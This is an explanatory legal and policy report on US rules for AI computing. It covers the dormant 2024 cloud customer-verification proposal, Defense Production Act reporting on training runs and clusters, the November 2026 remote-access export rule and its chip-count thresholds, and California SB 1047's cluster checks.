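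Commerce can now ask for more information, and Plainview has 15 days to answer each request, but the reporting rule gives Commerce no power to pause the run. Special measures require evidence of cyberattacks, and Araucaria has not carried out any. Even with such evidence, a decision on October 1 would not bind Plainview until late March under the 180-day rule, months after the run ends on December 9. Commerce could also review the transaction under separate powers over technology supply chains, an option mentioned in the proposal.

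If Norte doesn't report the run, Plainview is safe from penalty as long as it made all reasonable efforts to ensure that Norte complied. Once Plainview discovers the omission, it must ask Norte for proof that it has been fixed, and must suspend Norte's service if no proof arrives. If Plainview knew about the run and didn't report it, the maximum civil penalty would be twice the value of the contract. The contract covers 86.4 million chip-hours, which would be worth about $173 million at an assumed price of $2 each, so the maximum would be about $346 million.

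The proposed rule would not work well if Araucaria falsely told Norte that it was training dozens of small models. Norte would then have no knowledge of a covered run unless the facts made that claim implausible.

### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on April 29, 2024. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* had predicted that a final rule was likely within months. At the end of the year, Commerce still seemed to intend one. Its regulatory agenda, the list of rules it is working on, put the cloud proposal at the "Final Rule Stage", according to highlights reproduced in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024).

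President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) includes the separate 2024 training-report proposal in its highlights of the next agenda, but not the cloud proposal. It also lists a different rule whose title mentions "Cloud Computing Products and Services". According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, that rule concerns cloud services *supplied by* companies under a foreign adversary's control. It is meant to protect Americans from those services and doesn't cover foreigners renting American ones.

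The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* covers work planned from November 2025 through October 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the agenda lists rules that Commerce expected to issue or had postponed, completed or withdrawn, but it does not include the cloud proposal. The list is a selection, so the omission alone proves little. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, still lists the proposal as "processing consultation", a status dated to the day comments closed.

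Commerce does not appear to have officially said that it has finished or abandoned the rule, so the proposal is best described as dormant. No provider has to comply with any part of it. The 2026 remote access rule does not replace it, because that rule requires export licenses for chips and does not cover a hacker who rents one server.

The order behind the original half of the proposal is still in effect. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026), dated March 24, President Trump extended the cyber emergency for another year from April 1. The notice lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under that emergency and records that the AI order has been revoked. Commerce could therefore still use the 2021 order to impose special measures and to require American providers to check customers' identities.

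The duties concerning foreign resellers have weaker legal support, because Commerce based them on the AI order. Commerce might argue that the 2021 order is enough, since it already mentions verifying any foreign "sub-lessee" of American cloud services. The only order that called for the AI training reports is no longer in effect. However, the draft regulation's formal list of legal authorities never included that order. It cites the 2021 order, an earlier one on technology supply chains, and the emergency statutes. To revive the reports without a new order from the president, Commerce would have to show that these authorities were sufficient.

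## Can the US government compel reports on training runs and computing clusters?

The 2024 cloud proposal would have covered only foreign customers, so an American company could have trained a model of any size on American chips without anyone reporting it under that rule. To learn about domestic training, the Biden administration turned to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 so that industry could supply the military. The act lets the government demand information from companies, and Commerce used it to demand information from AI companies in January 2024, but a regular reporting duty never took effect. As of December 2026, no federal rule requires a developer or cluster owner to report a training run inside the United States, and the government's DPA authority to demand such reports expires on December 11 unless Congress extends it.

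### Which laws reach whom

Commerce has four main sources of authority for demanding information about computing.

| Authority | Whom it reaches | What officials can demand | Likely ground for a challenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act | Any person or company | Reports, records, inspections, sworn testimony | The information does not serve the act's defense purposes |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Parties to transactions with a foreign interest, during a declared emergency | Records and sworn reports before, during or after the transaction | No foreign interest, or no link to the emergency |
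| Export Control Reform Act | Exporters and others who handle controlled items | Records, and reports as a condition of a license | The activity is not an export or transfer |
| Technology supply-chain powers | Parties to transactions in technology from "foreign adversaries" such as China | Information about the transaction | No adversary designed, made or supplied the technology |

If a company in Texas trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips it owns, only the Defense Production Act (DPA) would clearly apply. IEEPA, the emergency law behind the cloud proposal, could apply if the company rented its chips to a French customer. The supply-chain powers, which rest on a 2019 executive order and on IEEPA, could apply if it bought servers from a company under Chinese control. Export controls would apply if it shipped the chips to Malaysia, but training a model at home is not an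 export. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill on renting controlled chips to foreigners, would not change that.

Export controls are the hardest of the four to challenge in court because Congress exempted them from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which companies sue federal agencies. Congress also gave them no expiry date. Companies can use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge a DPA reporting rule. They also risk less by refusing to comply with a DPA rule than with one issued under IEEPA. The DPA's own maximum penalty for willfully withholding information is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, while a civil penalty under IEEPA can reach twice the value of the transaction.

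### The reporting clauses and the 2024 survey

Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, dual-use foundation models, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Cluster reports had to include the cluster's location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order applied to training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second.

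On January 26, 2024, before Commerce had issued a regulation, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* confirms that major developers and compute providers had answered by the time BIS proposed a permanent rule that September. The DPA forbids officials to publish the answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense, so outsiders cannot judge how much the government learned.

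### What the 2024 training-report proposal would have added

The proposal, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have replaced the single survey with reports every quarter. An American company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

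BIS tripled the order's networking figure and dropped the requirement that the machines share a building. They only had to be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines belong to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joins them, even without a direct link. BIS left the biological models to a separate survey.

The reporting duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A French company training its model in Texas was therefore not covered, but the American owner of a large enough cluster was. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required the French company's cloud provider to report the run. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the new reports would take a total of 5,000 hours a year.

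Companies would have had to email notifications to BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to supply anything missing from its answers, and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop notifying BIS.

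This timetable would have given BIS up to six months' notice of a training run planned well ahead, but no notice of one planned quickly. For example, a developer might decide on April 20 to start training on May 1, using a cluster that just meets the reporting threshold. At 40% of its peak speed, the cluster would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. The developer would finish on May 30 and notify BIS on July 15, with detailed answers not due until the middle of August. BIS asked for comments on the schedule and advice on how to store information that it called extremely sensitive.

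The questions had to cover four topics:

- current and planned training, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company did about any problems
- anything else relevant to the models' safety and reliability, or to national security

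BIS was especially interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The list contains no question about where a cluster is or who uses it, even though the order had called for the location. BIS could have added such questions, because the list was a minimum. Under the rule as drafted, though, a cloud company reporting a cluster would not have had to name any customers unless BIS asked.

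### How many chips make a reportable cluster?

To convert the cluster threshold into chips, divide 10^20 by the speed of one chip. The proposal excluded sparsity, but it did not specify a number format. The answer for Nvidia's H100 therefore varies fourfold:

| Number format | H100 speed, trillion operations per second | H100s needed for 10^20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TF32 (a reduced form of 32-bit) | 495 | about 202,000 |
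| 16-bit | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | about 50,500 |

The owner of 70,000 H100s would be well below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and well above it in 8-bit. The words "theoretical maximum" favor measuring in the fastest format that developers can use for training, and some already train in 8-bit. BIS would have done better to name a format or to use total processing performance, which avoids the problem. Nvidia's newer chips can handle 4-bit numbers, which would further reduce the number of chips needed to reach the threshold if regulators accepted 4-bit as a training format.

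Whichever format applies, many clusters could perform a reportable run without being reportable themselves. As calculated earlier, about 32,500 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. An American developer renting them would have had to report the run, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the chips. The 2026 remote access rule applies to clusters of about 760 H100s or more.

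### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, ending the instruction to collect reports and the order's own thresholds. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Commerce's 2025 regulatory agenda still listed the training-report proposal, but no final rule is known.

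The revocation left in place the DPA, the 2012 executive order that delegates the act's survey powers to Commerce, and the regulations under which BIS routinely surveys defense-related industries. As long as the DPA is in force, Commerce could therefore send AI companies another mandatory survey without a new order from the president. It would be harder to finish the 2024 rule as written. The proposal also cited the 2012 order, but much of its justification and most of its questions came from the revoked one.

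The DPA has nearly expired several times, and it lapsed in the fall of 2025. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, dates the lapse to October and November. Congress then extended the act to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). It became law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

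As of December 5, the DPA is in force, but most of it expires in six days. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few provisions that never expire, and the information-gathering power is not among them.

In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would give the act a longer extension, through September 2031, but the bill had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Representative French Hill proposed the same extension as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill (*Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*).

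### Can a production law support permanent AI reports?

The wording of the DPA favors the government. It authorizes the president to require reports from any person as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS argued that the armed forces will depend on advanced models, so the government needs to know who can build them, how reliable they are and whether an enemy could sabotage them. BIS also wanted to prepare the defense industry for enemies who use such models to develop weapons.

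An opponent would reply that the information has to help *administer* the act, and the act is about production. Congress let the DPA's powers over prices, wages, credit and requisitioned property expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. The main remaining powers let the government have its own orders filled first and finance production. BIS said the reports would help it decide whether to stimulate the development of models, but it had not proposed to order or subsidize any. The opponent would therefore argue that asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist is safety regulation, for which Congress has passed no law.

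The objection is weakest against a count of developers and clusters, which is close to an ordinary industry study. It is stronger against detailed questions about dangerous abilities, especially if the answers would mainly help officials supervise the developer. The permanent schedule also strengthens it somewhat, since a "study" suggests a task with an end. But the act also authorizes reports "by regulation" and mentions studies as an example of the power, so a court need not limit the power to studies.

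Recent Supreme Court decisions make the outcome less certain. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, so judges would now decide for themselves what the DPA allows. But the Court accepted that Congress can deliberately leave an agency room for judgment, for example by using the word "appropriate", which appears in the DPA.

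*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. Requiring quarterly emails from at most 15 companies is probably not such a power. Barring a company from training until officials approved its answers might be, and would be hard to justify under a power to gather information anyway. *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) held that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. That ruling is less of a threat to reporting rules, because IEEPA explicitly mentions reports but not tariffs.

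No court is known to have ruled on the AI reports, and the revocation removed the immediate reason to sue. A new one-time survey would probably survive a challenge. The full 2024 proposal would be legally riskier, mainly because of its safety questions. Constitutional limits on searches would apply to both.

Presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of defense production. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress objected when President Biden used the Defense Production Act for clean energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration used the act in October 2026 to put $42 million toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. These examples make using the act to require AI reports look less unusual, but they concern the power to finance production and would not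 settle a case about the power to demand information.

### Orders and bills that might provide a firmer basis

President Trump's orders on AI have mostly avoided compulsion. An order of December 2025 told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but it did not itself require any company to report. In June 2026 he asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Participation is voluntary, and the government cannot block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). On September 29 the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry. At the announcement, the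 vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

A statute could name who must report, how often and with what penalty, and would end the argument over the DPA's purpose. Several bills would go further than reports:

- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations submit them to a federal testing program before deployment.
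- The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years.
- Senators were negotiating a bill in September 2026 that would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

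Officials could learn more about a known developer from an audit or a safety test than from a quarterly email. But audits and tests would do less to reveal unknown developers, which was the main appeal of requiring reports from cluster owners too. Eleven AI bills passed House committees in the summer of 2026, including one that would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. None had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

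## When does renting out a controlled chip require a US export license?

Renting out an advanced chip is still not an export in itself, and until late 2026 US export controls hardly touched the rental of computing power. Since November 19, 2026, a company that supplies advanced chips to a foreign data center has needed a license if it knows that the data center will provide more than the equivalent of 758 H100s of computing to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country. Suppliers also need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, regardless of who will rent them, unless the chips are for an American company.

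### Why BIS treated computing as a service

US export law applies to items, meaning goods, software and technical information. An export takes place when an item leaves the United States, and a reexport when it moves from one foreign country to another. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that a company letting customers run calculations on its machines over a network was providing a service outside the export rules, because it sent the customer no item. If the customer used the machines to move controlled data across a border, the customer was the exporter.

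In a second opinion, issued in January 2011, BIS said that cloud companies did not need export licenses for their foreign administrators, because the companies were not the exporters of their customers' data. The companies had asked because they employ many foreign engineers and some of their customers store controlled files. Showing controlled technical information to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

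BIS reaffirmed the 2009 position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In several opinions, BIS also allowed companies to let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as the users could not download the code and received no license key or controlled technology. All these opinions addressed the risk that something sensitive would leak through a rented machine, and BIS had little reason at the time to worry about the calculations run on it.

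### What the chip controls left open

On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China because of what Chinese organizations could compute with them. But its 2009 advisory opinion still treated providing computing power as an unregulated service, so a company in Shenzhen that could not import 5,000 chips could rent the same 5,000 in Singapore or Virginia without anyone needing a license for the rental.

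A year later, BIS restricted purchases through subsidiaries abroad with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From then on, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, sellers needed a license to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This test applied to the company that received the chips, so when a Singaporean data center bought them, the recipient was Singaporean even if a customer in Beijing would use every chip.

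BIS knew about the problem when it issued the 2023 rule and asked for public comments on the risks of cloud services. It did not regulate the rentals directly until three years later.

### Partial fixes in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have restricted where cloud companies could build. It would have required a license for advanced chips worldwide and given most countries a total allowance, measured in total processing performance (TPP). A cloud company could have applied for its own allowance, which would not have counted against the country's. The largest American companies would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and could have placed no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The bureau said in its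 questions and answers that the company that owned the computing power should apply.

The same rule added a control on the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) if training took more than 10^26 operations. A Chinese customer could still have trained such a model on rented American chips, but would have needed a license to export the weights to China. Published weights were exempt, and many Chinese developers publish theirs.

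BIS abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, and issued guidance the same day. Under the guidance, a seller might need a license to supply a foreign cloud company if the seller knew that the chips would train models for Chinese-headquartered clients and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who helped with such training might need one too. A chip seller seldom learns how its customer's clients will use a finished model, so this condition would rarely have applied.

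BIS also published a list of warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China. The signs included a buyer that had never ordered advanced chips before October 2022, and a data center that could not show it had enough power, cooling and space for the servers it wanted. Such signs can expose a shell company that plans to ship the servers onward, but they would not catch a genuine data center in Johor that has plenty of electricity and openly rents its machines to a Chinese company.

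The January 2026 policy on sales to China requires buyers there to screen remote users. It covers chips below 21,000 TPP, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The H200 qualifies, since it has the same TPP as the H100. The law firm Pillsbury lists further conditions, including testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a limit on shipments to China and Macau of half the amount the seller ships to American customers. The policy places no duty on data centers outside China.

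The May 2026 guidance closed a loophole that BIS had created when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. That rule had incorporated the 2023 headquarters test into its worldwide license requirement, so once enforcement stopped, sellers could argue that they no longer needed a license to supply Chinese subsidiaries abroad. NTD's news report *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce the license requirement for these subsidiaries. It was unclear how many chips they had received in the intervening year. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using those chips or forbid suppliers to service them. It also applied only to Chinese companies that acquired chips, so Chinese companies could still rent them from others.

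### What the 2026 remote access rule requires

BIS released the remote access rule in mid-November 2026, with an unusual statement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Because of a recent executive order, the rule uses "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", so "advanced SI semiconductors" are advanced AI chips.

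A new section of the export regulations, 15 C.F.R. § 744.24, contains the license requirement for data centers' suppliers. It applies the 2023 rule's headquarters test to the data center's customers. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the section covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. It also covers computing done "for" a company that meets the test, such as when a data center trains a model for a Chinese client. BIS is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. It will decide license applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban.

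Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the covered items as advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, is exempt when sold separately.

The supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of this use, a term with the same broad meaning as in the 2024 cloud proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long told exporters, in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, that they can normally accept what a buyer says unless a warning sign gives them reason to ask more. Under the new rule, BIS goes further and expects chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies.

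A company in Singapore with a 45% Chinese shareholder falls outside the license requirement if its headquarters are really in Singapore and it has no parent company. But if the Singapore office turns out to be a front for a company in Beijing, a chip seller that never asked about the shareholder will have trouble denying knowledge.

The test can also cover subsidiaries of companies based outside China. A French carmaker's subsidiary with its headquarters in Shanghai is itself "headquartered in" a D:5 country, wherever its parent is. The same is true of a subsidiary with its headquarters in Hong Kong, which counts as part of China. On a literal reading, the rule applies to a data center in Norway that rents either subsidiary enough chips. The rule would not apply if the carmaker's head office in Paris rented the same chips.

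An exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exception depends on what the customer runs, and the same chips can also train a language model, so a data center that relies on the exception needs some way of knowing what its customer is using the chips for.

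### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

A "significant" volume of computing means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

and the 758th chip crosses the line. Over 90 days at 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s perform

$$758 \times (989.5 \times 10^{12}) \times 0.4 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

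This is a lot of computing power, though far less than frontier developers use in 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its December 2024 model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which a cluster just above the threshold could perform in a little over four months. BIS's threshold therefore covers a company repeating one of the best-known Chinese training runs but leaves out most university projects.

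Newer hardware reaches the threshold with fewer chips. Nvidia sells its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, each chip has a TPP of 40,000 in the GB200 version and 60,000 in the later GB300 version.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | 16-bit operations in 90 days at 40% of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
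| Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 301 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 60,000 | 201 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

A data center can thus rent out four full GB200 racks but only two GB300 racks without reaching the threshold. The GB300 is no faster than the GB200 at 16-bit arithmetic. Its higher TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mostly to run finished models, and the export rules use whichever number format gives the highest TPP. A customer who trains in 16-bit therefore reaches the limit with a third less 16-bit computing power on GB300s than on GB200s.

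TPP also doesn't account for how long the chips are used. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year stays below 12 million TPP and can perform about 8.7 × 10^24 operations. A customer who rents 800 for a day exceeds that limit but can perform only about 2.7 × 10^22, less than a three-hundredth as many. BIS could have added a limit on chip-hours, but a speed limit alone is simpler for the chip seller, who has to decide whether it needs a license before anyone has used the chips.

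The rule adds up computing across "linked data centers", which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as sites that their operator has networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. For example, 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Stockholm that serve the same Chinese customer exceed the threshold only if the sites are linked. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines that serve customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest.

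It is less clear whether to add different *customers'* computing together. BIS refers to computing supplied to "companies" headquartered in the listed places in its summary of the rule, but to "an entity" in its fuller explanation. If twenty unrelated Chinese startups each rent 50 H100s from one data center, together they use 1,000 chips, well above the threshold, but none comes near it alone. The word "aggregate" favors counting them together, and a cautious operator would do so. Morrison Foerster calls the threshold and the aggregation method key issues for companies to raise with BIS before comments close on January 19, 2027.

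### When the chips are already abroad

A data center's customers can change after the chips arrive. Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s from an American server maker in January 2027, intending to rent them to Norwegian and German companies. The server maker has no reason to expect other customers and needs no license under § 744.24. In June, the operator rents 500 of the chips, or 7.9 million TPP, to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. In September, a Hong Kong company asks to rent another 300, which would bring the total to 12.7 million TPP. If BIS counts the two customers together, the operator needs a license before it accepts the Hong Kong company.

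The server maker is not at fault, because each transaction is judged by what the supplier knew at the time. The duty has passed to the operator, and it would apply equally to a later owner who had no part in the original purchase. The operator has this duty even if a foreign manufacturer built the servers. Export law often exempts foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply under § 744.24.

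BIS treats the September rental as a "transfer (in-country)", which US export law defines as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The rental can therefore be an export transaction even though no chip moves. An operator could object that under the 2009 opinion the customer receives only a service, and that the end user of the chips is still the company that owns them. BIS would reply that it may regulate what people use a chip for, and that it has added a forbidden use to the list. On this view, the opinion and the rule are compatible. Wiley similarly reads the rule as narrowing BIS's earlier position rather than completely reversing it.

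The argument is harder to make about data centers that were already serving Chinese companies when the rule came out, because neither the chips nor the customer changed on November 19. BIS has given these operators 90 days from the rule's effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license for services above the threshold. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS can impose these without proving that an existing rental was a transfer, by refusing the operator's next order of chips. For a data center that hopes to stay competitive, losing access to new Nvidia hardware could be worse than a fine.

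Operators have to obtain the license within those 90 days, not just apply for it. They also have reason to worry about earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used foreign data centers remotely. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" in the rule about the legal status of those arrangements. An operator who relied on the advisory opinions would want to settle the legal question before sending BIS a detailed account of its Chinese customers.

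### Five countries where most buyers now need a license

Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The rule also restores older license requirements for country groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

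The 12 million TPP threshold does not apply here. If a Malaysian company orders 100 H100s to serve a Malaysian bank, its supplier needs a license, even though no Chinese company is involved and the order is far below the threshold. BIS will probably examine the Malaysian company's customers most closely during the license application, because officials can ask about them before the chips leave.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this country license requirement, but their suppliers have to report the transactions (monthly, according to Stan). The exemption does not cover § 744.24. An American cloud company can therefore bring 5,000 chips into Singapore without a country license, but it needs a license for the same shipment if it plans to rent 1,000 of the chips to a company from Beijing.

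BIS has also warned governments that if they tolerate evasion, the United States may restrict imports from their countries, downgrade their countries' status under the export rules, or put local companies on the Entity List.

### Does the rule reach data centers inside the United States?

The license requirement probably does not apply to data centers in the United States. The summary at the head of the rule refers to "overseas data centers", the rule's stated purpose concerns computing power in foreign data centers, and BIS's press release describes the target as data centers "in third countries". The strongest evidence the other way is that BIS applies the requirement to data centers "wherever located", which sounds as if it includes those in the United States.

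Under the legal definitions, too, "wherever located" most likely means anywhere abroad. The license requirement in § 744.24 covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and delivering chips to a site in the United States is none of these. Trucking chips from California to Virginia is not an export. Chips that arrive from a factory in Taiwan are an import, not a reexport, because a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer has to take place within a foreign country.

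So a Beijing company could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia, about 13 times the threshold, without anyone needing a license under this rule. Economic sanctions would still block some customers, such as the government of Iran, and Americans may not knowingly help foreign weapons programs. The dormant 2024 cloud proposal would have required the provider to verify the Chinese customer's identity, but no general federal rule now requires this.

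Treating US and foreign data centers differently makes some sense, because American officials can subpoena an American provider's records and can act against a data center on US soil much more easily than one in Johor. But a Chinese customer gets the same computing power in both places and can take the trained model back to China from either. A rule that covers only foreign sites may even give Chinese companies a reason to rent in the United States.

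It is less clear when a license is required if the linked data centers are in different countries. If an operator links 500 H100s in Singapore to 500 in Oregon and rents them all to one Chinese customer, the customer has more than 15 million TPP, but only half of it is outside the United States. A strict reading of "linked data centers" would count both sites and require a license for chips going to Singapore. A reading based on the stated purpose would count only the chips in Singapore.

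### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind BIS's chip rules, to let Commerce control remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Remote access means, roughly, a foreigner using a controlled item over a network from a different location.

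With that power, Commerce could regulate the Beijing company's use of chips in Virginia because the company would be accessing them from abroad, even though the chips never left the United States. The American provider would have to apply for the license, and BIS could act without first finding a shipment or a change of use. It could therefore regulate a provider with a three-year-old cluster and no plans to buy more chips as easily as one placing a new order.

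The Act would also make the existing rule harder to challenge. BIS calls § 744.24 a "logical extension" of the older controls, but the rule depends on treating some rentals as changes in the use of hardware, which an operator could dispute. Naming remote access in the statute would largely settle that dispute for future rentals. But it could encourage a defendant in a case about earlier rentals to argue that Congress would not have needed to add the power if BIS already had it.

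The Act would not itself require any cloud company to turn customers away. Commerce would still have to write a rule deciding which chips, customers and amounts of computing to cover, and it could exempt American data centers.

As of early December 2026, the Senate is not known to have voted on the Act. Its supporters could also attach it to the annual defense bill, but no final version of that bill is known to include it. If the Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and win a new vote in the House.

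## What have state bills and licensing proposals asked of cluster operators?

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to check their customers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. No state is known to have enacted such a requirement since. Some proposals, none of which has become law, would go further and make operators register their clusters or get a license for them.

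### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) mostly concerned AI developers, but a short part of it required customer checks by anyone operating a cluster above Executive Order 14110's thresholds for computing speed (10^20 operations per second) and networking. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called these checks "know your customer" requirements in its analysis of the bill.

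Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, as calculated earlier. But the bill did not exclude sparsity, unlike the 2024 training-report proposal. At Nvidia's highest figure for the H100, 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, about 25,300 chips would have been enough.

The duties began when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered model". A covered model was either one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices, or a version of such a model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. An operator can't easily tell fine-tuning from training a new model, so a cautious operator would have started checking at the lower threshold. About 9,750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed reach that threshold in 90 days.

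The $100 million cost threshold would have weakened the rule as chips became cheaper to rent. A run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour. Below about $1.42 an hour, the same run would have cost less than $100 million, and the rule would not have covered it. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

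For customers above the threshold, an operator needed written procedures to:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, means and source of payment, email address and telephone number
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- validate this information and repeat the assessment before each further use, if the customer repeatedly used that much computing
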